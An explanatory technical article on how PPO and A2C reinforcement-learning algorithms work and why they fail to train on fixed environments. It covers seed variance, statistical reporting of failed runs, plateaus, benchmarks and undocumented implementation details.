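# When PPO and advantage actor-critic fail to train on a fixed environment

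## How PPO and A2C learn, and what failure on a fixed environment means

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards by trial and error. Both are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's rule for choosing actions so that actions that did better than expected become more likely. Researchers use them to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. The same code can learn one environment well and fail to learn another, or learn for a while and then lose what it had learned, even when each environment stays the same throughout training.

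### A small control task

In CartPole, a common first exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. At each time step the agent receives a state s (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and angular speed), picks an action a, and receives a reward r, here 1 if the pole still stands. When the pole tips too far, the episode ends and a new one begins.

The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, with a discount on later ones:

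Rₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At the common value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π(a|s; θ): a neural network with weights θ that takes in a state and gives a probability to each action. This network is the actor. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from a state. Its target is the value V(s), the average return when the policy acts from s onwards. The action value Q(s,a) is the average return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on, and the advantage is the difference:

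A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose the pole leans to the right. Pushing right gives an average return of 40, pushing left gives 10, and the policy does each half the time. The value of the state is then 25, so the advantage is +15 for pushing right and −15 for pushing left.

### From the policy gradient to the A2C update

Training has to change θ so that the expected return rises. In a single state the expected return is the sum over actions of π(a|s; θ) Q(s,a), and its gradient is the sum of ∇π(a|s; θ) Q(s,a). (Q also depends on θ, through later actions, but those contributions reappear as the terms for later steps.) The agent cannot compute this sum, because it tries only one action at a time. But ∇π equals π ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over actions that the policy itself takes:

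∇J = E[ ∇log π(a|s; θ) Q(s,a) ]

The gradient for a whole episode sums these terms over its time steps. The environment's probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out, and the agent needs no model of the physics.

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. In the example both returns are positive, so whichever action the agent tries becomes more likely, and it learns which action is better only from the difference between 40 and 10 over many tries. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state can reduce this noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. With V(s) as the baseline, the weight becomes the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that this choice gives almost the lowest possible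 variance.

A2C descends from an algorithm that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. Several copies of the agent act in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, so that the data at any moment cover a variety of states. After a short segment of k steps the algorithm estimates each advantage from the rewards it has seen, plus the critic's prediction for everything after the segment, minus the critic's prediction at the start:

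Âₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏ V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

The actor's weights then move in the direction

∇log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ) Âₜ + β ∇H

while the critic's move to reduce its squared prediction error. H is the policy's entropy, which is high when the probabilities are even and zero when the policy always takes the same action. Mnih and colleagues added this bonus because it discouraged the policy from settling too early on one poor action per state.

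In A3C, the asynchronous version, each copy updated the shared network at its own pace. A2C waits until every copy has finished its segment, then averages over them and makes one update. When OpenAI released its A2C code, it reported that the synchronous version performed better and that it had seen no evidence that the noise from asynchronous updates helped.

How far to trust the critic is a choice, and generalised advantage estimation makes it adjustable. Its building block is the critic's one-step surprise, δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and the estimate is a fading sum of these:

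Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0, the estimate uses one real reward and the critic's predictions, so it has little noise but is biased wherever the critic is wrong. At λ = 1, it is the whole observed return minus V(sₜ), which is noisy but right on average, however bad the critic is. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a prediction error eleven steps ahead gets about half the weight of one at the current step. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise. More samples average out noise, but even with unlimited data, a biased estimate can stop the algorithm from converging or lead it to a solution that is not even a local optimum. A2C corresponds to λ = 1, but its usual settings use segments of only five steps, so it still relies on the critic to estimate rewards beyond the end of each segment.

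### PPO's clipped objective

A2C uses each batch of experience once and then discards it. Taking several gradient steps on the same batch would save data, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that doing this with the plain policy gradient often led to "destructively large policy updates". The advantages are estimated for the states and actions of the policy that collected the data, so they apply less as the new policy moves away from it. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proposed an earlier method that limits this change directly. It maximises the estimated gain under a cap on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The underlying theory guarantees that every update improves the policy, but the practical algorithm only approximates that theory. PPO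 aims for a similar effect with ordinary gradient steps.

PPO alternates between collecting data and updating the policy. It first runs the current policy in N copies of the environment for T steps each, which yields a rollout batch of N × T transitions. It then splits the batch into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. One pass over the batch is an epoch, and after several epochs PPO discards the batch and collects a new one. On Atari games, Schulman and colleagues ran 8 copies for 128 steps, with minibatches of 256 and 3 epochs, which makes 12 gradient steps per rollout batch. On simulated robots, they used 2,048 steps, minibatches of 64 and 10 epochs, which makes 320 gradient steps.

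The objective uses the probability ratio, the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data:

ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ; θ) / π(aₜ|sₜ; θ_old)

L_clip = E[ min( ρₜ Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) ]

The first term inside the minimum is the estimated gain from the change of policy, and at ρ = 1 its gradient is exactly that of A2C. In the second term, the clip replaces any ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the interval. Taking the smaller of the two makes the objective pessimistic: a change in the ratio beyond the interval counts when it makes things worse and not when it makes them look better. The full objective subtracts the critic's squared error and adds the entropy bonus:

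L = L_clip − c₁ (V(sₜ) − Vₜ_target)² + c₂ H

Here c₁ and c₂ are weights, 1 and 0.01 in the Atari experiments. The robot experiments had no entropy bonus.

Take ε = 0.2 and an action that had probability 0.25 when the agent took it.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | What the gradient does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | raises the probability |
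| +2 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | reaches the edge |
| +2 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | nothing |
| −2 | 0.15 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | nothing |
| −2 | 0.375 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | lowers the probability |

With an advantage of +2, the objective grows until the probability reaches 0.30 and then stays flat at 2.4, so this sample stops raising the probability. With an advantage of −2, the sample lowers the probability only until it reaches 0.20.

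In the last row, the gradient remains nonzero even though the ratio of 1.5 lies well outside the clipping interval. The action was bad and has become more likely, so the minimum is the unclipped term, −3.0, and its gradient lowers the action's probability. The ratio can reach 1.5 because all states share the same weights, so updates that suit other samples also change this action's probability. For the same reason, clipping removes an incentive to move further from the old policy but does not bound the update. OpenAI's guide *Proximal Policy Optimization* notes that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one.

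A2C and PPO look like different algorithms. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, showed that they differ only in settings. If PPO takes a single gradient step on the whole batch, the old and new policies are still identical at that step, every ratio is 1 and there is nothing to clip. The authors matched the remaining settings as well, trained both on CartPole for 3,000 steps with the same seed, and got the same network from each. The usual values are far apart:

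| | A2C | PPO, Atari | PPO, simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per copy before an update | 5 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Epochs | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Minibatch | whole batch | 256 | 64 |
| λ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ε | no clipping | 0.1, falling to 0 | 0.2 |
| Optimiser | RMSprop | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.0007 | 0.00025, falling to 0 | 0.0003 |

Common PPO code also rescales the advantages in each minibatch and clips the critic's loss. When PPO succeeds where A2C fails, any of these differences could be the cause, not only clipping.

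### Why the problem moves when the environment does not

In supervised learning, the data set stays fixed while the network learns. A policy-gradient agent collects its own data, and *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) explains how that data changes as the agent improves. The policy visits different states, so the actor and critic receive different inputs. The returns also change, so the critic has to predict different values for the same states.

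CartPole shows how large the shift can be. If an untrained policy keeps the pole up for 20 steps, the discounted return from the start is about 18. Once the agent can balance for 500 steps, the return is about 99. A critic that learned the first value is then wrong by a factor of five, and every advantage estimate depends on the critic. The training data also change, from almost entirely falling poles to many near-upright poles on carts that drift towards the end of the track.

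A bad update also affects the next batch, because the agent collects it with the bad policy and may reach few of the states in which it used to do well. A supervised learner still has the same good data after a bad step. PPO has the added difficulty that each extra epoch fits the networks more closely to a batch that will soon be out of date.

### Fixed tasks, single levels and the usual benchmarks

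A "fixed environment" can mean one whose rules and rewards do not change during training, although episodes may start differently or take place in different layouts. In the stricter sense, it means a single level with one layout. The difference matters when diagnosing a failure, because an agent that solves 60% of its episodes across many levels may have mastered some levels and failed on others. Similarly, a poor score on levels the agent has never seen may be a failure to generalise rather than a failure to train. Neither explanation can apply when there is only one level.

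Six benchmarks supply most of the evidence:

- MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies in contact with the ground. In its standard tasks, such as Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the agent sets the forces at the joints to make a body move.
- Brax offers similar tasks on graphics processors and other accelerators. *SPO* (2024) warns that results from its four physics back-ends are not comparable.
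- Atari stands for the Arcade Learning Environment, a simulator of Atari 2600 video games.
- Isaac Gym, from NVIDIA, keeps both physics and training on the graphics processor. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021), in *Isaac Gym*, report tens of thousands of simultaneous environments on one processor.
- Procgen is OpenAI's set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates at random.
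- Kinetix is a space of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the agent must bring a green shape into contact with a blue one and keep it off any red one. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *Kinetix*, provide a random generator and 74 handmade levels.

### Four ways to fail

In some runs, the return never rises above that of a random policy. On the Kinetix level Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its goal, which lowers its reward, to gain enough speed for a jump. PPO trained on this level alone for a billion steps and never reached the goal. A PPO agent that had first trained on random levels solved it about 5% of the time without having seen it, and reliably after a little further training. In the 2017 Atari results, A2C finished at 0.0 on both Enduro, a driving game, and Freeway, where PPO finished at 758.3 and 32.5. Both algorithms finished at 0.0 on Venture. These final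 averages can't rule out that a run learned something and then lost it, but they show how completely the outcome on the same game can depend on settings.

Other runs learn and then plateau early, well below the achievable return. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) calls this a common failure mode in reinforcement learning. In its Kinetix experiments, standard configurations stopped improving before ten billion steps, while PPO with more than a million parallel environments kept improving up to a trillion. Without such a comparison or a known maximum score, a run that has plateaued early looks the same as one that has reached the highest achievable return.

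A run may also collapse after the agent has learned the task, with a large and lasting fall in return. Moalla and colleagues observed this on Atari and MuJoCo and connected it with loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to fit new targets.

The fourth pattern appears only when several runs are compared. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the sampled actions, and some set-ups succeed on only some seeds. Matthews and colleagues trained agents from scratch on hard Kinetix versions of Hopper and Walker, with five seeds each, and report that the agents could not complete the levels consistently. An average can easily hide this kind of variation, because a mean success rate of 40% over five seeds could come from five mediocre agents or from two perfect ones and three that learned nothing. Someone who needs one working agent would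 respond differently to each case. All four patterns describe the return but don't identify its cause, since one fault in the code can produce any of them.

### What the inventors of PPO claimed

OpenAI introduced PPO to make training more reliable. Its announcement said that policy-gradient methods are sensitive to step size. Progress is very slow if the steps are too small, and steps that are too large can cause "catastrophic drops in performance". OpenAI wrote that PPO was much simpler to implement and tune than the best alternatives and had become the company's default. The paper by Schulman and colleagues named robustness as a goal and defined it as being "successful on a variety of problems without hyperparameter tuning" (hyperparameters are settings chosen before training). It concluded that PPO methods have "the stability and reliability of trust-region methods".

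The main experiment supporting clipping, in "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms", covered seven MuJoCo tasks, with three seeds on each and a million steps per run. Scores were rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, then averaged over the 21 runs. Without any limit on the update, the score was −0.39, worse than random, because of a very bad result on HalfCheetah. Clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and penalties on the KL divergence scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Some limit on the update clearly helped. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is much weaker, because the best settings of each differ by only 0.08 and the paper gives no measure of spread.

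"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C and ACER, an actor-critic method that stores and reuses old experience. By average reward over the whole of training, which favors fast learning, PPO scored highest on 30 games, ACER on 18 and A2C on 1. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, which reflects final performance, ACER scored highest on 28, PPO on 19 and A2C on 1.

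Tuning and the small number of seeds both weaken this evidence for reliability. The settings for Atari differ from those for the robot tasks in almost every row of the table above, and ε = 0.2 was chosen through a search on seven tasks before PPO was compared with other methods on MuJoCo, so the results don't show success without tuning. Each task was also run with only three seeds. If one run in five failed on some environment, all three runs would still succeed about half the time, and the results would not show the problem.

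## Measuring whether training has failed

A failed run may mean that the method does not work on the environment, or only that the seed was unlucky. Researchers usually try to tell these apart by training a few agents with different seeds and averaging their returns. With so few runs, the averages can differ even when two methods perform equally well, and they can also hide failures.

### Identical settings, different results

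Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor) ten times on HalfCheetah with the same hyperparameters and a different random seed each time. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter of the runs behind them, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 when averaged over the whole of training. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large when there is no real difference. Both groups used the same algorithm and hyperparameters, but if they had been two different algorithms, one would have looked clearly better.

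This shows that chance can produce such a gap, but not how often it does. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a few of them put most of the good runs in one group. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) took 42 runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and counted how often a test at the 5% level found a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal variances, found a false difference slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, and five runs represent the full range of outcomes poorly.

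The seed fixes the initial weights, the sampled actions, the choice of minibatches and any randomness in the environment. It does not control all randomness, because many operations on graphics processors give slightly different results each time they run, as Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) point out in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Since each agent collects its own data, a small early difference can make runs with the same seed diverge.

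Runs from the same seed can give different results, so fixing a seed that gave a good result does not make a method reliable. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained PPO to pick 15 of 103 Taiwanese stocks each day. Five runs from one seed differed by up to 390 percentage points in excess return over the test period.

### How many successes are enough

Counting failures requires a definition of success, preferably one chosen before the first run starts. On CartPole, success could mean an average return above 450 over the last 100 episodes. Some published results use the highest score an agent reached at any point in training, which would count a run as a success even if its performance later collapsed.

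The choice can reverse the ranking of two algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined CURL and DER, which both learn Atari games from little data. CURL's published score was based on such maxima and was higher than DER's. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its score was far higher than CURL's.

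Suppose that each run fails independently with probability f. The probability that n runs all succeed is then (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that n successes leave open, at 95% one-sided confidence, is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

f_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all five runs succeed, f_max is 45%. A method with that failure rate would still succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty.

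| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

For more than about 20 runs, f_max is close to 3/n. Bringing the bound below 5% takes 59 runs if none fail, or 93 if one fails.

The number of training runs needed depends on the purpose. Someone who needs one working agent can train five and keep the best. Even with a failure rate of 45%, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the five will work. The best agent's score will overstate its performance, because it was selected partly for luck, so that agent needs to be tested again on new episodes. Someone who claims that a method trains reliably needs far more than five runs.

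### Two-peaked outcomes

A mean can hide failed seeds, even when it is reported with the standard deviation. Suppose 70 of 100 runs reach a task's maximum score of 100 and the other 30 score 0. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 46, so a plot of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation covers 24 to 116. That band excludes every failed run and extends above the maximum score. Many papers instead plot the standard error, which is only 4.6 here. It measures uncertainty about the mean and shrinks as the number of runs grows, even if 30% of them still fail.

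Real PPO results can look much like this. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, for ten million steps per run. On pendulum-swingup, where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs failed, and their scores fell outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean. They also tested whether scores from PPO and a second algorithm, SAC, were normally distributed. Only about 32% of the distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. Most of the others were lopsided or had two peaks.

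They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as a share of the possible range of scores, and plotting the learning curves of the runs at those percentiles. This range would show the failures on pendulum-swingup. But a narrow range is good only if the scores are high. On 26 of the 48 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark with scores from 0 to 1,000, even the 95th-percentile PPO run averaged below 200 over all of training. On such tasks, the range may be narrow because nearly all the runs do badly.

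*RLDISCOVER* (2026) used a language model to evolve reinforcement learning algorithms and based most of its results on three seeds. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, runs either solved the task, with a return of around −130, or failed at −200, so the paper used ten runs and published each return. The baseline failed in all ten. The evolved algorithm failed in two, and its mean return was −144.9. It is more informative to report that eight of the ten runs solved the task, with an average return of −131 among those eight, than to report the overall mean.

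A single trained agent's scores can also have two peaks. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten A2C agents on the Atari game Q\*bert and had each play 100 games. The mean score of 2,425 was among the least common scores, because the same agent sometimes did well and sometimes badly. On Space Invaders, the two peaks appeared only when they pooled the scores of all the agents. A single average per seed cannot distinguish an inconsistent agent, as on Q\*bert, from training that produces different agents, as on Space Invaders.

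Environments with many layouts add another source of variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the effects of training seeds, maps and random evaluation episodes because each needs a different remedy. More evaluation episodes make each agent's score more precise, but estimating how often training fails requires more training runs.

### Runs needed to compare two set-ups

Someone who changes a setting to cure a failure then has to check whether the change helped. Two errors are possible: finding an improvement that does not exist, and missing one that does. Power analysis gives the number of runs that keeps both risks acceptably low. If the scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting is Δ, the number of runs for each set-up is roughly

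n ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ² ≈ 16 σ² / Δ²

The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives figures for reinforcement learning on language models, where success rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Detecting an improvement of 5 points takes 16 seeds per set-up, detecting 3 points takes 44, and detecting 2 points takes about 99.

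Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, another algorithm for continuous control, on HalfCheetah. The versions differed in how they added exploration noise. With five seeds each, the mean returns were 3,523 and 4,905, but the standard deviations were 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. They calculated that a test with five seeds had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of that size, compared with 19% for ten seeds. When they then used ten seeds, the test gave p = 0.0037.

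The weak point of this method is σ, which researchers have to estimate from a few pilot runs. Colas and colleagues showed that an estimate from five pilot runs can easily be 40% too low. In one of their examples, that error reduced the number of runs that seemed necessary from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more final runs than the calculation calls for.

When outcomes have two peaks, it is natural to compare success rates, but this takes even more runs. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports that some seeds solved unseen equations while others got stuck in short loops of actions. The stuck agents could solve training equations, so this was a failure to generalise. With a proposed remedy, 6 of 8 seeds succeeded, compared with 3 of 5 without it, and a significance test gave p ≈ 1. The paper suggests at least 20 seeds per group, which is still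 far too few to detect a difference of this size. If the true success rates are 60% and 75%, the standard calculation requires about 150 runs per group.

### Scores over a whole benchmark

To compare algorithms on a whole benchmark, researchers have to combine scores from many tasks into one. A few tasks with very high scores can dominate the mean, while the median over tasks would not change if nearly half of the tasks scored zero. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the rescaled scores, pooled from all runs on all tasks.

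Agarwal and colleagues express uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. A program draws N runs at random from the N runs on each task, allowing repeats, and recomputes the interquartile mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The researchers tested these intervals on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with 100,000 training steps each. Ten runs per game gave good intervals, but three runs gave intervals that were too narrow.

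Several published rankings became doubtful under this analysis:

- On Atari 100k, DER may be better than OTR, a rival with a higher published score.
- On Atari games with 200 million frames of training, M-IQN had claimed a higher median than Rainbow, but their intervals overlapped heavily.
- On the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those that they claimed to improve on.
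- On Procgen, UCB-DrAC had claimed to improve on PLR, but its chance of beating PLR on a randomly chosen game was only 40–50%.

The interquartile mean is the wrong measure of reliability on one environment, because it discards the worst quarter of the runs. If 5 of 20 runs score 0 and the other 15 score 100, the mean is 75, but the median and the interquartile mean are both 100.

Advice about the bootstrap also depends on the number of tasks. Agarwal and colleagues could use it with ten runs per game because they pooled 260 scores. For a single environment, Colas and colleagues advise against it with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's test. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but advises checking the distribution first, since a t-test may need fewer runs when its assumptions hold.

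### Recognising a plateau

If every run stops at the same return, more runs won't show whether that return is the maximum or a plateau below it. To tell, you need to know the maximum. It is obvious on CartPole, because an episode ends after a fixed number of steps, but unknown on most benchmarks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, the score of 1,000 is an upper limit, but it may be that no policy can reach it.

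A reference policy that scores higher than the trained agent is enough to show that the agent has plateaued below the optimum, even if the reference is not optimal itself. Lin and colleagues scored fixed portfolios under the same objective that PPO was maximising. A typical portfolio of 15 random stocks, bought once and never traded, scored higher than every family of networks they had trained. They also started PPO from a policy that already scored well, and training made it worse. So PPO had not reached the limit of the task. However, an agent may still be far from the optimum even if no known policy does better.

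Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the optimal policy first and building the environment around it. In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) generate a random neural network and define it as the optimal policy. The reward at each step depends on how close the agent's action is to the network's, so they can calculate exactly how far the agent falls short of optimal at any moment. But because the optimal action always earns the highest reward at each step, these tasks cannot reproduce an obstacle like the one in Car-Ramp, where the agent has to accept a lower reward at first.

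Converse optimality is a construction that does allow such trade-offs. It uses costs, which the agent has to minimise, and begins with a chosen optimal cost V(s) and a chosen policy. It then derives an environment in which

c(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

is zero for the chosen policy's action and never negative for any other action. Here c is the cost of a step and s′ the next state. This condition proves that no policy can do better.

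In a one-dimensional example without discounting, each step costs s² + a², and we choose 2s² as the optimal total cost. The dynamics s′ = 1.22s + a satisfy the condition, and the best action is a = −0.82s. That step costs 1.67s² and moves the system to 0.41s, where the remaining cost is 0.33s², so the total is 2s². Without control, the state would grow by 22% a step. A trained agent with a total cost of 3s² is 50% above the optimum, even if its learning curve is flat.

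*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 160 such problems, which Yaremenko and colleagues first published in 2025. Each problem was an unstable system with three state variables. Two PPO pipelines differed only in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. One used Adam and the other used RAdam, a variant that takes more cautious steps early in training. Each pipeline trained on 80 of the problems, and the researchers divided each agent's cost by the known optimum. The variance of this ratio was about 2.59 times as large for one optimiser as for the other (p ≈ 0.000017), so the standard deviation was about 1.6 times as large.

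The choice of optimiser, which many papers mention only in a table of settings, can thus affect how consistently PPO trains. The variance ratio does not show which optimiser is better on average or measure variation between seeds on a fixed environment. The two optimisers trained on different problems, so the spread in scores combines randomness in training with differences between the problems, and only repeated runs on the same problem could separate them. The p-value is probably too small, because the test assumes normally distributed scores, but scores that are ratios and cannot fall below 1 are likely to be skewed. The proof of optimality applies to continuous time, while the agent acted in discrete steps, so step size affects the results.

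Later versions avoid the last problem by constructing the task in discrete steps, and *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. Ouerdane and colleagues used such tasks to compare PPO and A2C with the optimum. On a simulated vehicle that responds to its controls with a delay, PPO came close to the optimum and A2C remained far from it. An ordinary benchmark could have shown that PPO was ahead, but not that it had little room to improve. These tasks are artificial and mostly smooth, so they are useful for testing an algorithm or its code but cannot be used to find the best achievable return on someone else's environment.

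### Reporting in 2026

The use of multiple training runs still varies widely. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a survey, describes 5 to 20 runs with a mean and standard deviation as standard. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that 38 did not discuss multiple runs or variance, while only 22 trained several agents and analysed the variance. The review cites 20 runs as a reasonable minimum, and 50 or more for complex environments.

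Lin and colleagues used a more informative method. They trained 100 agents and counted how many passed a fixed bar. Twenty-nine of the 100 earned more than a buy-and-hold investor, who bought every stock at the start and kept it. The median return was +190%, but two agents returned +1,128% and +2,222%, which would have inflated a mean. The counts also made it possible to judge a new learning rate. In the years used for tuning, the new rate raised the number of agents that beat the market benchmark from 67 to 86. In the later test period, the number that beat buy-and-hold rose only from 29 to 35, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.36).

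## Choosing an implementation: details that papers leave out

People who train PPO usually start from someone else's code. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, tested five popular implementations on 56 Atari games, with five agents per game and hyperparameters matched to the original paper. Half of the agents trained with OpenAI's Baselines (which contains the original PPO code), Stable-Baselines3 or CleanRL outscored a professional human tester. Fewer than 15% of those trained with RLlib or Tianshou did.

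Henderson and colleagues had found similar gaps between three versions of TRPO. With the same policy network and two million training steps on HalfCheetah, the original code averaged 1,939, the version in the rllab library averaged 834, and the one in Baselines averaged 205. On Hopper, Baselines came first with 2,828 and rllab last with 1,303, so no version was best on both tasks. The three versions trained their critics differently, and rllab's critic was a linear function instead of a neural network.

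### Nine details in OpenAI's code

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the PPO paper with the code in Baselines. They found nine additions that the paper omits or barely mentions, and that the corresponding TRPO code lacked:

1. Value clipping limits how far the critic's predictions move in one round of updating.
2. Reward scaling divides rewards by a running measure of how much returns vary.
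3. Orthogonal initialisation sets the starting weights, with a different scale for each layer.
4. Learning-rate annealing shrinks the step size over the run.
5. Reward clipping cuts off rewards outside a range such as −10 to 10.
6. Observation normalisation rescales the inputs to mean 0 and variance 1.
7. Observation clipping cuts off inputs outside a range, usually −10 to 10.
8. The networks use the hyperbolic tangent as the activation function between layers.
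9. Gradient clipping shrinks the combined gradient of actor and critic if it is longer than 0.5.

Reward scaling keeps a discounted sum of the rewards received so far,

Rₜ = γ Rₜ₋₁ + rₜ

and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of all the values of R up to that point. If an environment's designer multiplies every reward by 1,000, the standard deviation also grows by 1,000 and the agent learns from the same numbers as before.

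Reward scaling also makes returns easier for the critic to fit as the agent improves. As CartPole episodes lengthen from 20 steps to 500, the discounted return grows from about 18 to 99. If R restarts with each episode, its standard deviation is about 5.2 in the short episodes and 24.5 in the long ones, so the scaled return rises only from 3.5 to 4.0. The adjustment lags because the running statistics still include the early episodes. Scaling also shrinks the agent's reward for the same event during training, even though the environment never changes.

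The code does not subtract the mean reward. Every reward in CartPole is 1, so subtracting the mean would make every reward zero and remove the incentive to keep the pole up.

Value clipping applies PPO's pessimistic clipping to the critic. Its loss is

max[ (V − V_target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V_target)² ]

Suppose the critic's old prediction is 3.0, the target is 4.0 and value clipping uses ε = 0.2. Once the new prediction V rises above 3.2, the clipped loss term is the larger of the two and no longer depends on V, so this sample stops updating the critic. The effect of value clipping therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. With unscaled rewards, a CartPole critic would need about 400 rollout batches to move its prediction from 18 to 99 in steps of 0.2, unless updates from other samples moved it further.

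Orthogonal initialisation starts each layer with weight vectors at right angles to one another, which keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the network. Baselines scales these initial weights by √2 in the hidden layers, 1 in the critic's output layer and 0.01 in the policy's output layer. Because the policy's output weights are so small, a new agent with discrete actions chooses almost evenly among them in every state, instead of starting with arbitrary preferences.

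Annealing lowers the learning rate linearly to zero, from 0.0003 in the MuJoCo settings. This reduces the damage a noisy gradient can do late in training, but it also makes the learning rate at each step depend on the planned length of the run. After 500,000 steps, the learning rate has halved in a run of one million steps but fallen only 5% in a run of ten million. A learning curve may flatten towards the end because the updates have become tiny, even if the agent could still improve.

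### Which of the details matter

To see which details PPO needs, Engstrom and colleagues switched the first four on and off in all 16 combinations. Testing all nine would have taken too many runs. For each combination, they trained agents on Humanoid and Walker2d with a range of learning rates and five seeds, and kept the rate with the best average. Reward scaling, initialisation and annealing each had a significant effect, and the highest scores required all three. They found no evidence that value clipping helped. Each combination had only five seeds, but each detail was on in eight combinations and off in the other eight, so every comparison is between 40 agents with the detail and 40 without it.

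Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks while varying more than 50 implementation choices. They found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold. The initialisation scheme mattered little, but smaller initial weights in the policy's output layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. The benefit that Engstrom and colleagues found may therefore come mostly from how the layers were scaled rather than from the orthogonal weights.

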